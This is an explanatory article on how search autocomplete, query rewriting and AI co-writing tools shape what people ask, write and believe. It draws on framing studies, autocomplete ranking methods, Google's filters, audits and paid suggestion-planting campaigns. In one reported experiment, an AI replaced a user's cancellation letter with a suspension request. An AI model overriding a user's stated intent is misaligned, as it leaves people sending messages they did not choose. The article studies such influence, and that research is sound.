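# How autocomplete, query rewriting and AI writing assistants shape the questions people ask

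## Where software enters the forming of a question

Autocomplete, query rewriting and AI writing assistants supply words to people who are still working out what they want to ask or say. Autocomplete suggests ways to finish a query or sentence while the user is typing it. Query rewriting, also called reformulation, replaces the user's words with others before a system searches or generates an answer. An AI writing assistant drafts, continues or edits prose using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more. These features save typing, repair spelling and help people who don't know the technical word for what they are looking for. They can also affect what someone asks, before that person has seen any answer.

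### One inquiry from keystroke to conclusion

Suppose a town council will soon vote on whether to allow fracking, which releases gas from deep rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. A resident wants to form an opinion before the public meeting. She types "should our town allow fr" into a search engine and sees several suggested completions, including one that adds "near drinking water" and another that adds "pros and cons". She had no particular aspect of fracking in mind, but she clicks the first of these, and her question is now about drinking water.

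The results are hard to get through, so she turns to a chat assistant and asks, "is it safe to let them drill near us?" Because a search engine can do little with "them" and "near us", the assistant rewrites the query, perhaps as "hydraulic fracturing health risks residential areas". It may also turn her question into several simultaneous searches, a technique called fan-out, for example one on groundwater, one on earthquakes and one on regulation. Those searches would leave out tax revenue and the experience of the next town over. Depending on the product, she may never see which searches the assistant ran.

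Under the answer, the chat window shows two complete suggested questions that she can click. One is "How can residents object to a drilling permit?" It presupposes that she wants to object, and clicking it is less work than writing her own question. Some products also show suggested questions before a conversation starts.

Then she writes to the council using a language model that supplies text for her to accept, edit or ignore, which is called co-writing. After "I am writing to", the tool proposes "express my concern about". *Reactive Writers* (2026), which examines how co-writing changes people's engagement with ideas, treats such tools as a case of algorithmic influence, because merely offering a suggestion can shape a text's content and direction. If the suggestions favour one side of an issue, by design or through the model's training, the tool is an opinionated assistant. Its lean is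 the option its settings favour when more than one choice is defensible. Finally, she asks the tool to tidy the draft, and it changes "I'm not sure the benefits are worth it" to "The benefits do not justify the risks."

Nobody lied to her or told her how to vote, and she may have done better than she would have alone, since she might not have thought of groundwater. But her neighbours have the same search box and writing tool. If their questions and letters grow more alike, the result is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of questions, ideas or texts across people that can happen even when each person's own work improves.

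### The stages of a decision

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon divided decision-making into phases, which *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems* (Pomerol and Adam, 2008) lists as intelligence, design, choice and review. Intelligence, in its military sense, means finding out what is going on and what needs deciding, and design means working out possible courses of action. A slightly different division is more useful for the devices above. It splits intelligence in two and ends with justifying (giving reasons to other people) instead of review (looking back at past choices).

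| Stage | What the resident does | Where software can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Settles on "is it safe?" rather than "is it worth it?" | Autocomplete, suggested questions |
| Gathering information | Reads about groundwater | Query rewriting, fan-out |
| Listing options | Considers a ban, a permit, a permit with conditions | Suggested questions, the assistant's answer |
| Choosing | Decides to oppose the permit | A recommendation, if she asks for one |
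| Justifying | Writes to the council | Co-writing, AI editing |

The table describes kinds of work more than a fixed order, because people return to earlier steps. The resident, for example, may read something about royalties and then change her question.

Most research on people deciding with AI focuses on the choice itself. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe the conventional model in that literature, in which a system makes a recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and the user either accepts it or uses their own judgment instead. They propose a broader model in which an interface offers any number of cues, each of which can shape a person's reasoning in ways that go beyond reliance on the system.

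The conventional model has a natural measure, the override rate, which is the share of an AI's recommendations that the human rejects or changes. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a blueprint for software that advises clinicians, describes how a clinic would collect it. The clinician accepts, modifies or rejects each recommendation, which should take no more than a click or two, and the system logs that response along with what the clinician did instead. If clinicians modified 30 of 200 recommendations and rejected another 10, the override rate would be 20 per cent.

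Laboratory studies use similar measures. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7 per cent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3 per cent of those where it agreed. These figures are easy to interpret because the experimenters had fixed the question and both possible answers in advance. The resident's question was still changing while the software influenced it, and she received no recommendation that she could have overridden. The argument that override rates miss early influence is based on this difference.

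### Why the wording of a question matters

Question framing is choosing what to ask, and in which terms, before anyone considers an answer or a recommendation. The best-known evidence that framing affects decisions comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose A and 28 per cent chose B.

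Another 155 people read the same story with different descriptions of the programs. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain option, and 78 per cent chose the gamble. Programs A and C are the same, since saving 200 out of 600 people means losing 400, and B and D are the same gamble.

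Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the sure rescue looks better than the gamble. But 400 certain deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so when the outcomes are described as losses, the gamble looks better. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.) The wording sets the reference point. In their account, people first frame the acts and outcomes and then evaluate them, and the frame depends partly on how someone presents the problem and partly on the decision-maker's own norms and habits.

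Framing can do harm even if neither answer to the disease problem is wrong. In another problem, the researchers gave 150 people two choices to make together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, which 73 per cent picked, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Only 3 per cent picked the risky gain with the sure loss. The popular pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760, while the unpopular pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. The unpopular pair is $10 better whatever happens, and when the researchers showed 86 other people the combined outcomes, every one of them chose it. So a frame also determines which matters people consider together. A resident who thinks about the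 drilling permit one evening and the school budget the next may reach a worse pair of answers than one who considers them side by side.

Language models are sensitive to framing too. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares the advice that models give when a prompt states the same probabilities as gains or as losses. The wording mostly changed whether a model gave a definite recommendation, and seldom turned a yes into a no. Loss wording also raised the risk scores that models assigned. The size of the effect varied between models. The framing of a question can therefore carry over into the answer, where the user may mistake it for the assistant's independent assessment.

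*Public perceptions of shale gas in the UK* (McNally, Howley and Cotton, 2018) compared two ways of asking about fracking. Interviewers in York, in the north of England, alternated between two questionnaires, with 100 people answering each. Support was 28 per cent when the question was about "fracking" and 51 per cent when it was about "using hydraulic pressure to extract natural gas from the ground". The wording also changed which objections people raised. Water contamination was the most common worry among people asked about "fracking". It came last among the main worries of people given the longer phrase, who more often said that gas would distract from renewable energy. The sample is small and local, though, and the longer phrase leaves out the fracturing of rock, so the two groups did not have quite the same information.

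*Does It Really Make a Fracking Difference?* (Kromer, Goidel and Climek, 2017) reports a tighter comparison, made by telephone in two American states. Both groups heard about the injection of water, sand and chemicals, but only one heard the name of the process. In Louisiana in 2012, 52 per cent wanted the state to encourage drilling when the interviewer left the name out and 39 per cent when it was used. A second survey a year later gave almost the same gap. In Maryland the difference was about four points and not statistically significant. The Louisiana respondents who heard the name were not clearly more hostile to drilling. In 2012, 26 per cent of them answered "don't know", compared with 13 per cent of those who did not hear it, which looks more like hesitation than a change of mind. McNally and colleagues trace most of the York gap to a greater sense of risk, whereas Kromer and colleagues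 found no significant change in how safe people thought the process was.

Completing "fr" as "fracking" involves the same kind of choice the pollsters made. The effect may not be the same size, because a survey respondent has to answer the question as asked, while a person at a search box can ignore the suggestions.

### Questions that never come up

The wording of a question matters only once someone has raised it. The political scientist Robert Dahl studied who held power in New Haven, Connecticut, by following actual decisions. As a rough test of a person's influence, he used how often they successfully initiated an important policy or vetoed someone else's. In *Two Faces of Power*, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962) objected that this test detects only one kind of power. People can also exercise power by sustaining the values and procedural rules that keep certain issues out of public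 view. When this works best, it leaves no trace in any decision on a specific issue.

Their example was a citizens' commission that dealt with the mayor, Richard Lee. The commission had not vetoed the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the commission would also have vetoed nothing if it were so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike.

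They added that people who dominate in this way may not know it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. That part of the argument applies fairly well to software. A list of completions can leave out the question of who would pay to seal the wells afterwards, even if no engineer decided to leave it out. Other parts apply less well, because the resident can type a question that the box does not offer, while a citizen of New Haven could not single-handedly put an item on the city's agenda.

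Dahl partly anticipated this. He granted that an elite might shape ideas so thoroughly that people agree with it without noticing, but held that nobody could confirm this without examining specific key decisions. His demand is reasonable, since influence that leaves no trace is easy to allege. Researchers who study search boxes and chat windows are better placed to meet it than those who studied city politics, because they can show different suggestions to randomly assigned groups and compare what the groups then ask.

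### Asking, writing and believing

Such comparisons can detect a change in what people ask, write or believe, but a change in one is poor evidence of a change in another. The resident may search for drinking water because the phrase was there to click, and keep the opinion she started with. She may accept "express my concern about" because it is late and the sentence is good enough. Or the answers she read may have changed her mind, though she never writes to anyone. Researchers can use query logs and clicks to study what people ask, and can have readers judge what they write. To learn what people believe, researchers have to ask them separately, and a survey taken minutes after the task cannot show how long a change lasts.

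Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, measured what people wrote separately from what they believed. They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant configured to argue for one side. A panel of 500 independent judges rated the opinions in the posts, and the writers completed a separate attitude survey. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts and the survey answers, and the survey answers are the evidence that it affected the writers' beliefs.

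An experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) shows that the text people send with an AI's help can differ from what they decided to send. Participants were to send a letter of cancellation, but in one condition the AI substituted a letter asking for a suspension. Of the 60 people in that condition, 52 (86.7 per cent) sent a letter, compared with 88.3 per cent of those whose AI complied. But 45 of the 52 sent the suspension letter, and seven sent a cancellation. The researchers asked participants about their final intention only after the letters had gone, so the result does not establish whether they missed the switch or noticed it and went along with it.

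Readers infer what a writer believes from the text, so *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) measures distortion by how other people perceive the writer and their opinions, rather than by how many words the AI changed. The council will read in the resident's letter that the benefits do not justify the risks, and will count her as an opponent.

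## How search autocomplete chooses its suggestions

When the resident has typed "should our town allow fr", the search engine has a fraction of a second to produce a short list of completions. It builds the list mostly from what other people have searched for, then reorders it and removes some entries. Search companies keep the details private, though Google publishes a general account of its own system. The most exact descriptions come from engineers who build search boxes for shops and app stores.

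### From a prefix to a ranked list

*Seasonality Based Reranking of E-commerce Autocomplete Using Natural Language Queries* (Verma, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes Walmart's system and divides autocomplete into matching and ranking. Matching finds possible completions for the prefix, the letters typed so far. It can do this with a prefix tree, for instance, which stores queries letter by letter so that queries with the same beginning share a branch. Ranking orders the candidates by how likely the user is to want them.

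The simplest ranking rule is popularity. Verma and colleagues credit it to Bar-Yossef and Kraus (2011), who named it MostPopularCompletion:

$$MPC(p) = \arg\max_{q \in C(p)} w(q), \qquad w(q) = \frac{f(q)}{\sum_{i \in Q} f(i)}$$

Here *p* is the prefix, *C(p)* is the set of completions that start with it, and *f(q)* is the number of times the query *q* appears in the search log *Q*. The weight *w(q)* is the query's share of all logged searches. The rule picks the completion with the largest share, or the top ten for a list of ten.

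Suppose the log holds 60 searches for "should our town allow fracking near drinking water", 40 for the same question ending in "pros and cons", and 25 for "should our town allow free parking". The question with 60 searches comes first, whatever the resident had in mind. Dividing each count by the same total does not change the order, but it turns the count into an estimate of how probable each search is. That estimate holds only while people keep searching for the same things in the same proportions.

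What people search for often changes with the season, so engineers adjust the ranking for the time of year. Verma and colleagues give each query a seasonality score for each month, which is its share of that month's searches divided by the sum of its shares in all twelve months. A query with a steady share scores one-twelfth, or about 0.08. One that makes up 0.12 per cent of searches in December and 0.01 per cent in every other month scores 0.52 for December. They then trained a neural network to predict these scores from a query's wording, so that they could score rare queries too. A week before Memorial Day, the older ranking gave three kinds of memory foam bedding for the prefix "memo". The adjusted ranking listed "memorial day flowers" first. In a live test, the change raised the value of goods sold by 0.25 per cent on iPhones and 0.34 per cent on Android phones, though at a looser standard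 of statistical significance than researchers usually accept.

Google says its software considers other factors besides how common a query is, including the query's language, the user's location, trending interest and the user's own past searches. In a 2020 explainer, Google gave the example of "driving test", which brings up different completions in California and Ontario, including the Canadian spelling "centre" in Ontario. Google also said a trending query can appear even if it is not the most common.

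Personalisation may affect autocomplete suggestions less than the word implies. *Personalized Query Auto-Completion Through a Lightweight Representation of the User Context* (2019), a study using eBay data, describes a system that retrieves the most popular completions and then reorders them to suit the user. In a design like that, a query too rare to be retrieved can't be suggested, however well it suits the person typing.

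### Completions that nobody has searched for

A system can't use popularity to rank completions for a prefix that no one has typed before. *Chat-Ghosting* (2025) compares methods for completing messages to chatbots. In one of its test sets, 94 per cent of the messages were new to the system, and the popularity rule never completed those correctly. It completed the rest correctly about half the time. Chat messages are longer and more varied than web searches, so the gap is probably smaller in a search box.

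One fix is to build completions from parts. A method in *Efficient Neural Query Auto Completion* (2020) takes the last word or fragment, looks up frequent endings that start with it, and attaches them to the words before. It could turn "should our town allow fr" into "should our town allow free wifi", even if nobody had asked that before. Google does something similar with long queries, predicting part of the search instead of the whole. It says these predictions draw on word patterns across the web as well as on real searches.

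A language model can also write the whole list of suggestions. *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Apple researchers built for searching a catalogue of mobile apps. The system retrieves past queries and matching apps, with details such as ratings and how often a query led to a download. It puts these into a prompt, and the model writes an ordered list. A large model prepares lists in advance, and a smaller one handles prefixes that have no stored list.

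To train the model, the researchers score each list on six things: relevance to the prefix, expected engagement (such as clicks or downloads), safety, variety, whether each suggestion returns real search results, and whether the retrieved material supports it. The total is a weighted sum, which drops to zero if the list is in the wrong format. They then train the model on pairs of lists for the same prefix, teaching it to prefer the list with the higher total. They use only pairs whose totals differ by a clear margin.

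The order now depends on six weights rather than a count, and Yuan and colleagues say they tune these weights to business needs and user-experience goals. A company that raised the weight on engagement would get different suggestions from the same log. In a live test on 10 per cent of traffic, users typed 5.44 per cent fewer characters and adopted suggestions 3.46 per cent more often. These figures don't measure whether people ended up with the search they had meant to make.

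In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced a redesigned search box with AI suggestions that "go beyond autocomplete" and help users formulate a question. The announcement doesn't explain how these suggestions work, so Google's published explanation of autocomplete may not cover them.

### What Google removes

After ranking comes removal. Google uses automated filters first, and employees then take down predictions that break its rules and got through, along with close variants. Its general rules exclude dangerous, harassing, hateful, sexually explicit, terrorist, violent and vulgar content. Autocomplete also has four rules of its own:

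- No prediction may read as a position for or against a political figure or party, or as a claim about participation in an election or its integrity.
- No prediction may make a health claim that could be medically hazardous.
- No prediction may attach disparaging or sensitive terms to a named person.
- No prediction may read as an accusation of a serious malevolent act without well-established or expert evidence.

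Google allows exceptions, for instance when a prediction has educational value or helps people follow current events. The filters also block predictions that would lead to little reliable content, such as rumours just after a news event. Google warns users that it might not remove a prediction they report.

A completion that linked a named councillor to bribes from a drilling company would probably break these rules, but "fracking near drinking water" breaks none of them. The election rule covers politicians, parties and the voting process, so it allows a completion that steers a question about a local policy towards the subject where one side's case is strongest.

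The filters also remove harmless suggestions. Google concedes that it is especially cautious with names and may block predictions that don't violate its policies. It argues that anyone can still type the full query and get the results. That is a good answer for people who know what they want to ask, but it is less helpful to someone like the resident, who was using the list to find out what to ask.

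### The missing Trump suggestions

The best-documented dispute over removed suggestions began after a gunman shot at Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, in Butler, Pennsylvania, on July 13, 2024. About two weeks later, users posted screenshots of Google's search box. According to AP's *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024), typing "attempted assassination of tr" brought up attempts on Harry Truman and Gerald Ford but not the one on Trump, and typing "President donald" brought up Donald Duck and Donald Regan, a former Treasury secretary. Trump and several members of Congress spread the claim that Google was interfering in the election.

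Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improved Autocomplete Predictions After Trump Criticism* (2024) reproduces Google's two explanations. Google said its protections against predictions about political violence were out of date and didn't account for a real attack. It described the "president donald" problem as a separate bug, which also affected searches for Barack Obama and left "vice president k" with no predictions while Vice President Kamala Harris was running against Trump. In a letter to Senator Roger Marshall that The Washington Times (2024) quoted, a Google vice president added that the filter blocked "hypothetical political violence against current figures" but not against historical ones. That would explain why the predictions included Truman but not Trump.

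According to FOX Business, Marshall still demanded that Google's top executives testify under oath, and the House Oversight Committee asked the company for documents on how it designs autocomplete. PolitiFact reported that Google had begun releasing fixes on July 29, one day after Marshall raised the matter publicly.

The evidence supports Google's explanation but doesn't prove it. AP found no sign of election interference, and full searches about the shooting returned plenty of results throughout. The fact-checking service VERIFY typed in "Biden assassination attempt" and "Harris assassination attempt" and got no suggestions for those either. That fits a general filter, but it is a weak test, because neither event had happened and few people would have searched for them. Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told AP that the popularity rule alone might explain a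 gap in suggestions, if Google counted searches over a long period and rarely updated its system. He and another specialist agreed that it would be extremely hard for outsiders to prove bias in such a system. Outsiders would need far more than a few searches, and collecting data on a large scale could trigger Google's defences against automated copying.

### When suggestions feed the log

The company chooses to remove some suggestions, but the ranking can also drift away from what people want without anyone intending it, because the log records the queries users submitted, including the suggestions they accepted.

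In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 55 want query A and 45 want query B. Autocomplete lists A first, and 40 users accept it regardless of what they wanted. If those 40 are representative of the group, 18 of them wanted B. The other 60 users search for what they wanted.

| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who want it | 55 | 45 |
| Users who accept A because it is first | 40 | – |
| Users who search for what they wanted | 33 | 27 |
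| Searches in the log | 73 | 27 |

Tomorrow's ranking starts from 73 searches for A and 27 for B, so a lead of 10 has become a lead of 46. If the next 100 users want the same things and behave the same way, the counts will again be 73 and 27, so the lead does not keep growing by itself. But A is now hard to move out of first place. If interest shifts until only 30 users in 100 want A, it still gets 40 searches from the people who take whatever is first and 18 from the rest, and this total of 58 keeps it ahead. B overtakes A only when fewer than 17 users in 100 want A.

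The figure of 40 is invented, and a search engine could weaken the effect by counting accepted suggestions for less than typed queries. But the same distortion can affect the tests engineers use. Verma and colleagues tested their ranking on about 400,000 prefixes by checking how high it placed the query the user finally submitted. Such a test counts a person who wanted B and settled for A as someone who wanted A.

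*Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (Haak and Schaer, 2022) cites the case of Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, who took legal action against Google in 2012 over defamatory suggestions that linked her name to prostitution. The press coverage led more people to search for and click on the same phrases. The case shows how a feedback loop between searches and suggestions can start, but the news alone would have produced many of those searches, and nobody outside Google can say how many came from the suggestions.

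### Planted searches

If autocomplete ranks suggestions by logged searches, anyone who can add searches to the log can change the ranking. In *Game of Missuggestions*, Wang, Mi and colleagues (2018) found dozens of businesses selling this service. Some paid people in different places to search for a client's phrase by hand. Others had customers install software that searched for each other's phrases. One Chinese service gave clients code for their websites that made each visitor's browser send searches in the background.

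The researchers bought a campaign from an American provider. Its workers searched Google for the chosen phrase, clicked through to a website the researchers had set up, and clicked another link there. The site recorded visits from 102 different computers, at an average of 5.4 a day. Within a month the phrase was the first suggestion. This was a single purchase with no comparison phrase, but it shows that a small campaign can be enough when few people search for anything similar. A question about drilling in one small town would be a much easier target than a question about a president.

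To estimate how common it was to plant suggestions by faking searches, Wang and colleagues collected 114 million suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo. Their software first picked out about one million whose meaning did not fit the typed words, such as an obscure brand name after a general question. It then examined the search results for those, because the researchers reasoned that faking searches is easier than filling the web with relevant pages. It flagged 0.48 per cent of Google's suggestions, 0.37 per cent of Bing's and 0.2 per cent of Yahoo's. Flagged phrases stayed on Google's list for 34 days on average, compared with 63 days for legitimate ones.

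Those rates are estimates based on which suggestions look planted. The researchers had only 150 confirmed examples to learn from, and they acknowledge that outsiders can hardly verify that a given suggestion was bought. Real searches by keen customers of an obscure product might produce suggestions that look the same. The data also date from 2017, and Google may have changed its defences since then. Nearly all the examples were commercial, and loans were the worst-affected category. Planted political questions would be harder to catch with this method, since terms like "fracking" and "drinking water" are related anyway.

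### Audits of suggestions for politicians

Outsiders can't see the log or the filters, so they study the lists of suggestions. Most audits use politicians' names, which make it easy to compare groups such as women and men.

A single list of suggestions has about ten entries, which is very little to analyse. To collect more, Robertson, Jiang, Lazer and Wilson (2019) used a method they called recursive algorithm interrogation in *Auditing Autocomplete*. A program enters a starting query, saves the suggestions, enters each of those as a new query, and repeats the process to build a tree. They used it to compare Google with Bing, not to test for bias. According to Haak and Schaer, they found that Google's suggestions were more numerous and more diverse.

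Another approach is to collect the first list repeatedly. Haak and Schaer (2021), in *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, analysed suggestions that a program had collected from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo twice a day for 34 months, starting in 2017. They sorted the suggestions into personal matters, places, and politics and economics, and gave more weight to those near the top, where users look most. The resulting score for politics and economics averaged 0.70 for male politicians and 0.49 for female politicians, and political suggestions appeared about one rank lower for women. Older politicians had more political suggestions and fewer personal ones. But the politicians' recorded characteristics together explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in the political score.

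A year later the same researchers found the opposite, that women had a larger share of political suggestions than men. For this 2022 audit, Haak and Schaer applied the recursive method to 55 leading German politicians on Google over two days in February. They added each letter of the alphabet to every name, which gives up to 270 suggestions at the first level instead of ten, and followed the suggestion trees eight levels down. They dropped one politician, Gerd Müller, because most of the suggestions were about the footballer.

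Haak and Schaer suggest that the first list may differ from the rarer suggestions further down, or that their way of sorting short phrases into topics may not work well enough. The samples also differed, with more than 1,200 politicians of known gender in the earlier study and a few dozen prominent ones in the later one. The 2022 result could also be due to chance, because it was only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.045) and the researchers ran many such tests. The 2021 figures are the better guide to what a user sees first, although they cover only suggestions that the researchers could reduce to a single word.

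Neither audit can show what causes a difference. If women in politics get fewer political suggestions, people may be searching for them differently, earlier suggestions may have led people to do so, or a filter may be removing some phrases for one group more than the other. The 2021 program also sent no search history, so it received the suggestions that a user with no history would get.

In *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians*, Pradel, Haak and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly the lists change. They collected 46.6 million Google suggestions for 793 politicians in ten countries from January 2019 to December 2020. They compared lists using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of suggestions two lists share divided by the number of different suggestions in both together. In the German lists for Angela Merkel, then chancellor, seven of nine suggestions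 were the same on January 18 and February 1, 2019, which gives 7/11, or 0.64. Between June 6 and June 20, she visibly trembled at a public event, and "trembles", "sick" and "parkinson" appeared in the list. Only three suggestions remained from the earlier list, which gives 3/15, or 0.2.

Suggestions changed most in a politician's own country, where average stability was about 0.14 lower on the scale from 0 to 1. They also changed more for female politicians than for male ones, but only by about 0.01, which is statistically detectable in a sample this large but too small for a user to notice. Pradel and colleagues interpret faster change as a sign of greater public interest. That is plausible in Merkel's case, but Google also updated its search system during those two years, which may explain some of the change.

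## What autocomplete does to searches and opinions

Audits record which suggestions a search engine offers but not what people do with them. For a suggestion to change the resident's opinion of fracking, she has to choose it over the question she would have typed, and the pages it brings up have to change her mind. There is good evidence that people favour suggestions at the top of the list, and that changing the words of a search can change what people believe just afterwards. There is much less evidence on how often autocomplete replaces a question somebody already had in mind. The best-known experiment on the whole process, from suggestion to vote, comes from a single research group and can't support the group's most striking claim.

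### When people take a suggestion

In *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014) analysed 1.6 million queries from the logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. People used suggestions lower in the list less often, and their use of suggestions varied with the kind of query. In 38 per cent of cases they took a suggestion just after typing the last letter of a word, perhaps because people tend to pause there.

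Search logs don't record why people choose the top suggestion most often. The search engine may have put the query they wanted at the top, or they may choose whatever is there. To separate these explanations, Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues gave 25 people 14 search tasks, such as finding the height of Machu Picchu, and tracked their eyes (*An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion*, 2014). The suggestions appeared in the search engine's own order in about half the searches and in random order in the rest, and none of the participants noticed the difference.

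Nearly everyone looked at the list of suggestions, typically for about 1.2 of the six seconds it took to write a query. When the suggestions were in their normal order, people looked at the first for 555 milliseconds on average and at the last for 24. When the order was random, they still looked at the first for 524 milliseconds, although it was no longer likely to be the best. The top suggestion's position mattered more than its quality, as people chose it in 16.3 per cent of searches with the normal order and 16.9 per cent with the random one.

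When the suggestions were shuffled, people who opened any result pages opened about 2.4 on average, compared with 2.0 under the normal order, which suggests that they had sent slightly worse queries. The estimated probability of using a suggestion also fell, from 29 to 19 per cent, but with so few participants that drop could be due to chance.

Hofmann and colleagues report that people sometimes monitor the list of suggestions while they type, sometimes ignore it, and sometimes search it for a spelling or a complete query. The study doesn't show how often a suggestion changes somebody's question, because the researchers supplied the questions. A person who has to find the height of Machu Picchu may accept different wording but is unlikely to ask about something else. Suggestions could more easily influence what the resident asks after typing "should our town allow fr" with no particular aspect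 in mind.

### Which suggestions attract clicks

The content of a suggestion matters too. The psychologist Robert Epstein has studied this since 2016, when the online news outlet SourceFed alleged that Google was hiding negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton, then a US presidential candidate. Yahoo gave ten negative completions for "hillary clinton is", and seven of Bing's eight were negative. Google gave only "hillary clinton is winning" and "hillary clinton is awesome". Google denied favouring any candidate and cited its rule against disparaging predictions about named people.

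*America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, includes a preprint in which Epstein and four colleagues describe five experiments on what they call the search suggestion effect. *Computers in Human Behavior* published a version in 2024. In the first experiment, 609 Americans saw lists of search suggestions for the vice-presidential candidates Tim Kaine and Mike Pence, and had to click one suggestion in each list or type their own. One list for each candidate included "scandal", and the other had "office" in the same place. The "scandal" suggestions drew 41.6 per cent of clicks, 5.8 times as many as "office". Among undecided voters the ratio was 14.8.

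A second experiment, with 1,126 people, placed "scandal" at random in one of the four positions. It drew 45 per cent of clicks overall, and its share rose the higher it appeared. Participants' politics also affected their choices. Liberals clicked "scandal" 48.7 per cent of the time for Pence, the conservative, and 30 per cent for Kaine. Conservatives clicked it 51 per cent of the time for Kaine and 24 per cent for Pence.

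Epstein's team attributes the extra clicks to negativity bias, the tendency of unpleasant things to attract more attention than neutral or pleasant ones. But "scandal" is also more interesting than "office", so the team's next two experiments used words that were about equally common and exciting. "Suicide" had a 45 per cent chance of a click, against 10 per cent for a neutral or positive word. "Execution" and "racism" had a 37 per cent chance, against 14 per cent. The pattern is consistent, though it rests on four negative words.

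The fourth experiment also varied the length of the list. The negative suggestion drew 51 per cent of clicks in lists of two, 39 per cent in lists of four and 23 per cent in lists of eight. People given longer lists were somewhat less likely to type a query of their own. The team weighed these two trends and concluded that four suggestions give a search engine the most control over people's searches. The team's own figures contradict this conclusion, since the negative suggestion drew its largest share of clicks in lists of two. If it were right, the conclusion would reflect badly on Google, which showed four suggestions on most computers from 2010 to 2017.

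All four experiments asked people with no question of their own to pick from a list of suggestions that stayed on the screen. The results show which suggestions people prefer, but not how often someone who had come to ask about royalties would choose "near drinking water" instead.

### How the words of a search affect beliefs

If the resident clicks "near drinking water", she will read different pages. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested how much that matters in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They propose that people choose search terms that lean towards what they already believe and that search engines return pages closely matching those terms, so a search meant to inform people leaves their beliefs largely unchanged.

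People's beliefs are related to the search terms they choose, but only weakly. Researchers asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics, including nuclear energy and crime rates, and for a search term they would use to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Between 9 and 34 per cent of terms leaned either way, depending on the topic. The correlation between people's beliefs and the direction of their terms ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, so beliefs explained at most about 6 per cent of the variation. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 other people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent of that group said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed.

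So most people began with a fairly neutral search. That weakens the case for blaming users, and it means autocomplete could add a slant the original search didn't have.

The search words had a much larger effect on beliefs. In six studies with 1,658 participants, researchers randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their opinion. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and by 1.39 for nuclear energy, with the other four topics in between. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large.) Because the assignment was random, earlier beliefs can't explain the gap.

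To test whether the search term alone could change people's beliefs, Leung and Urminsky gave 251 people different search terms about caffeine but showed them all the same balanced results. Their beliefs did not differ. This suggests that beliefs change because of the results people read, and that seeing "near drinking water" in a list would do little to the resident's opinion unless she read the results for that search.

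What people searched for also affected a small practical decision. The researchers had 346 Dutch undergraduates search for either the health benefits or the health risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. Of those who had looked up the benefits, 52 per cent took the caffeinated version, compared with 36 per cent of those who had looked up the risks.

Chatbots produced a similar result. Another 774 people read ChatGPT's answers to slanted questions. Their opinions on petrol prices, crime rates and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which way the questions leaned, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5, which is now outdated.

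Giving people opposite phrases to search makes the effect as large as it can be. In a more natural test, 751 people wrote their own search terms about caffeine. About half then used those terms, and the rest searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own terms, each additional point of belief before the search went with 0.64 additional points afterwards, compared with 0.55 among those who used the balanced search. The direction of people's search terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64. People kept their beliefs mostly for other reasons, such as already knowing something about coffee.

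### Broadening a narrow search

Leung and Urminsky then looked for ways to weaken the effect. Having people search a second time did not help, although only 130 people took part in that study. In another, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. When the researchers first asked them to consider how the opposite search might have changed their view, the gap between the groups shrank from 1.67 points to 0.87.

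Changing the results worked better. The researchers built a search engine that let people type any query about caffeine but sometimes showed results for a different one. People who saw results for "caffeine health risks and benefits" ended up with beliefs between those of people shown only risks and people shown only benefits. They rated these results as no less useful or relevant than other participants rated the results of their own searches. A later version alternated results for the user's own query with results for the balanced one, which also shifted beliefs without lowering ratings.

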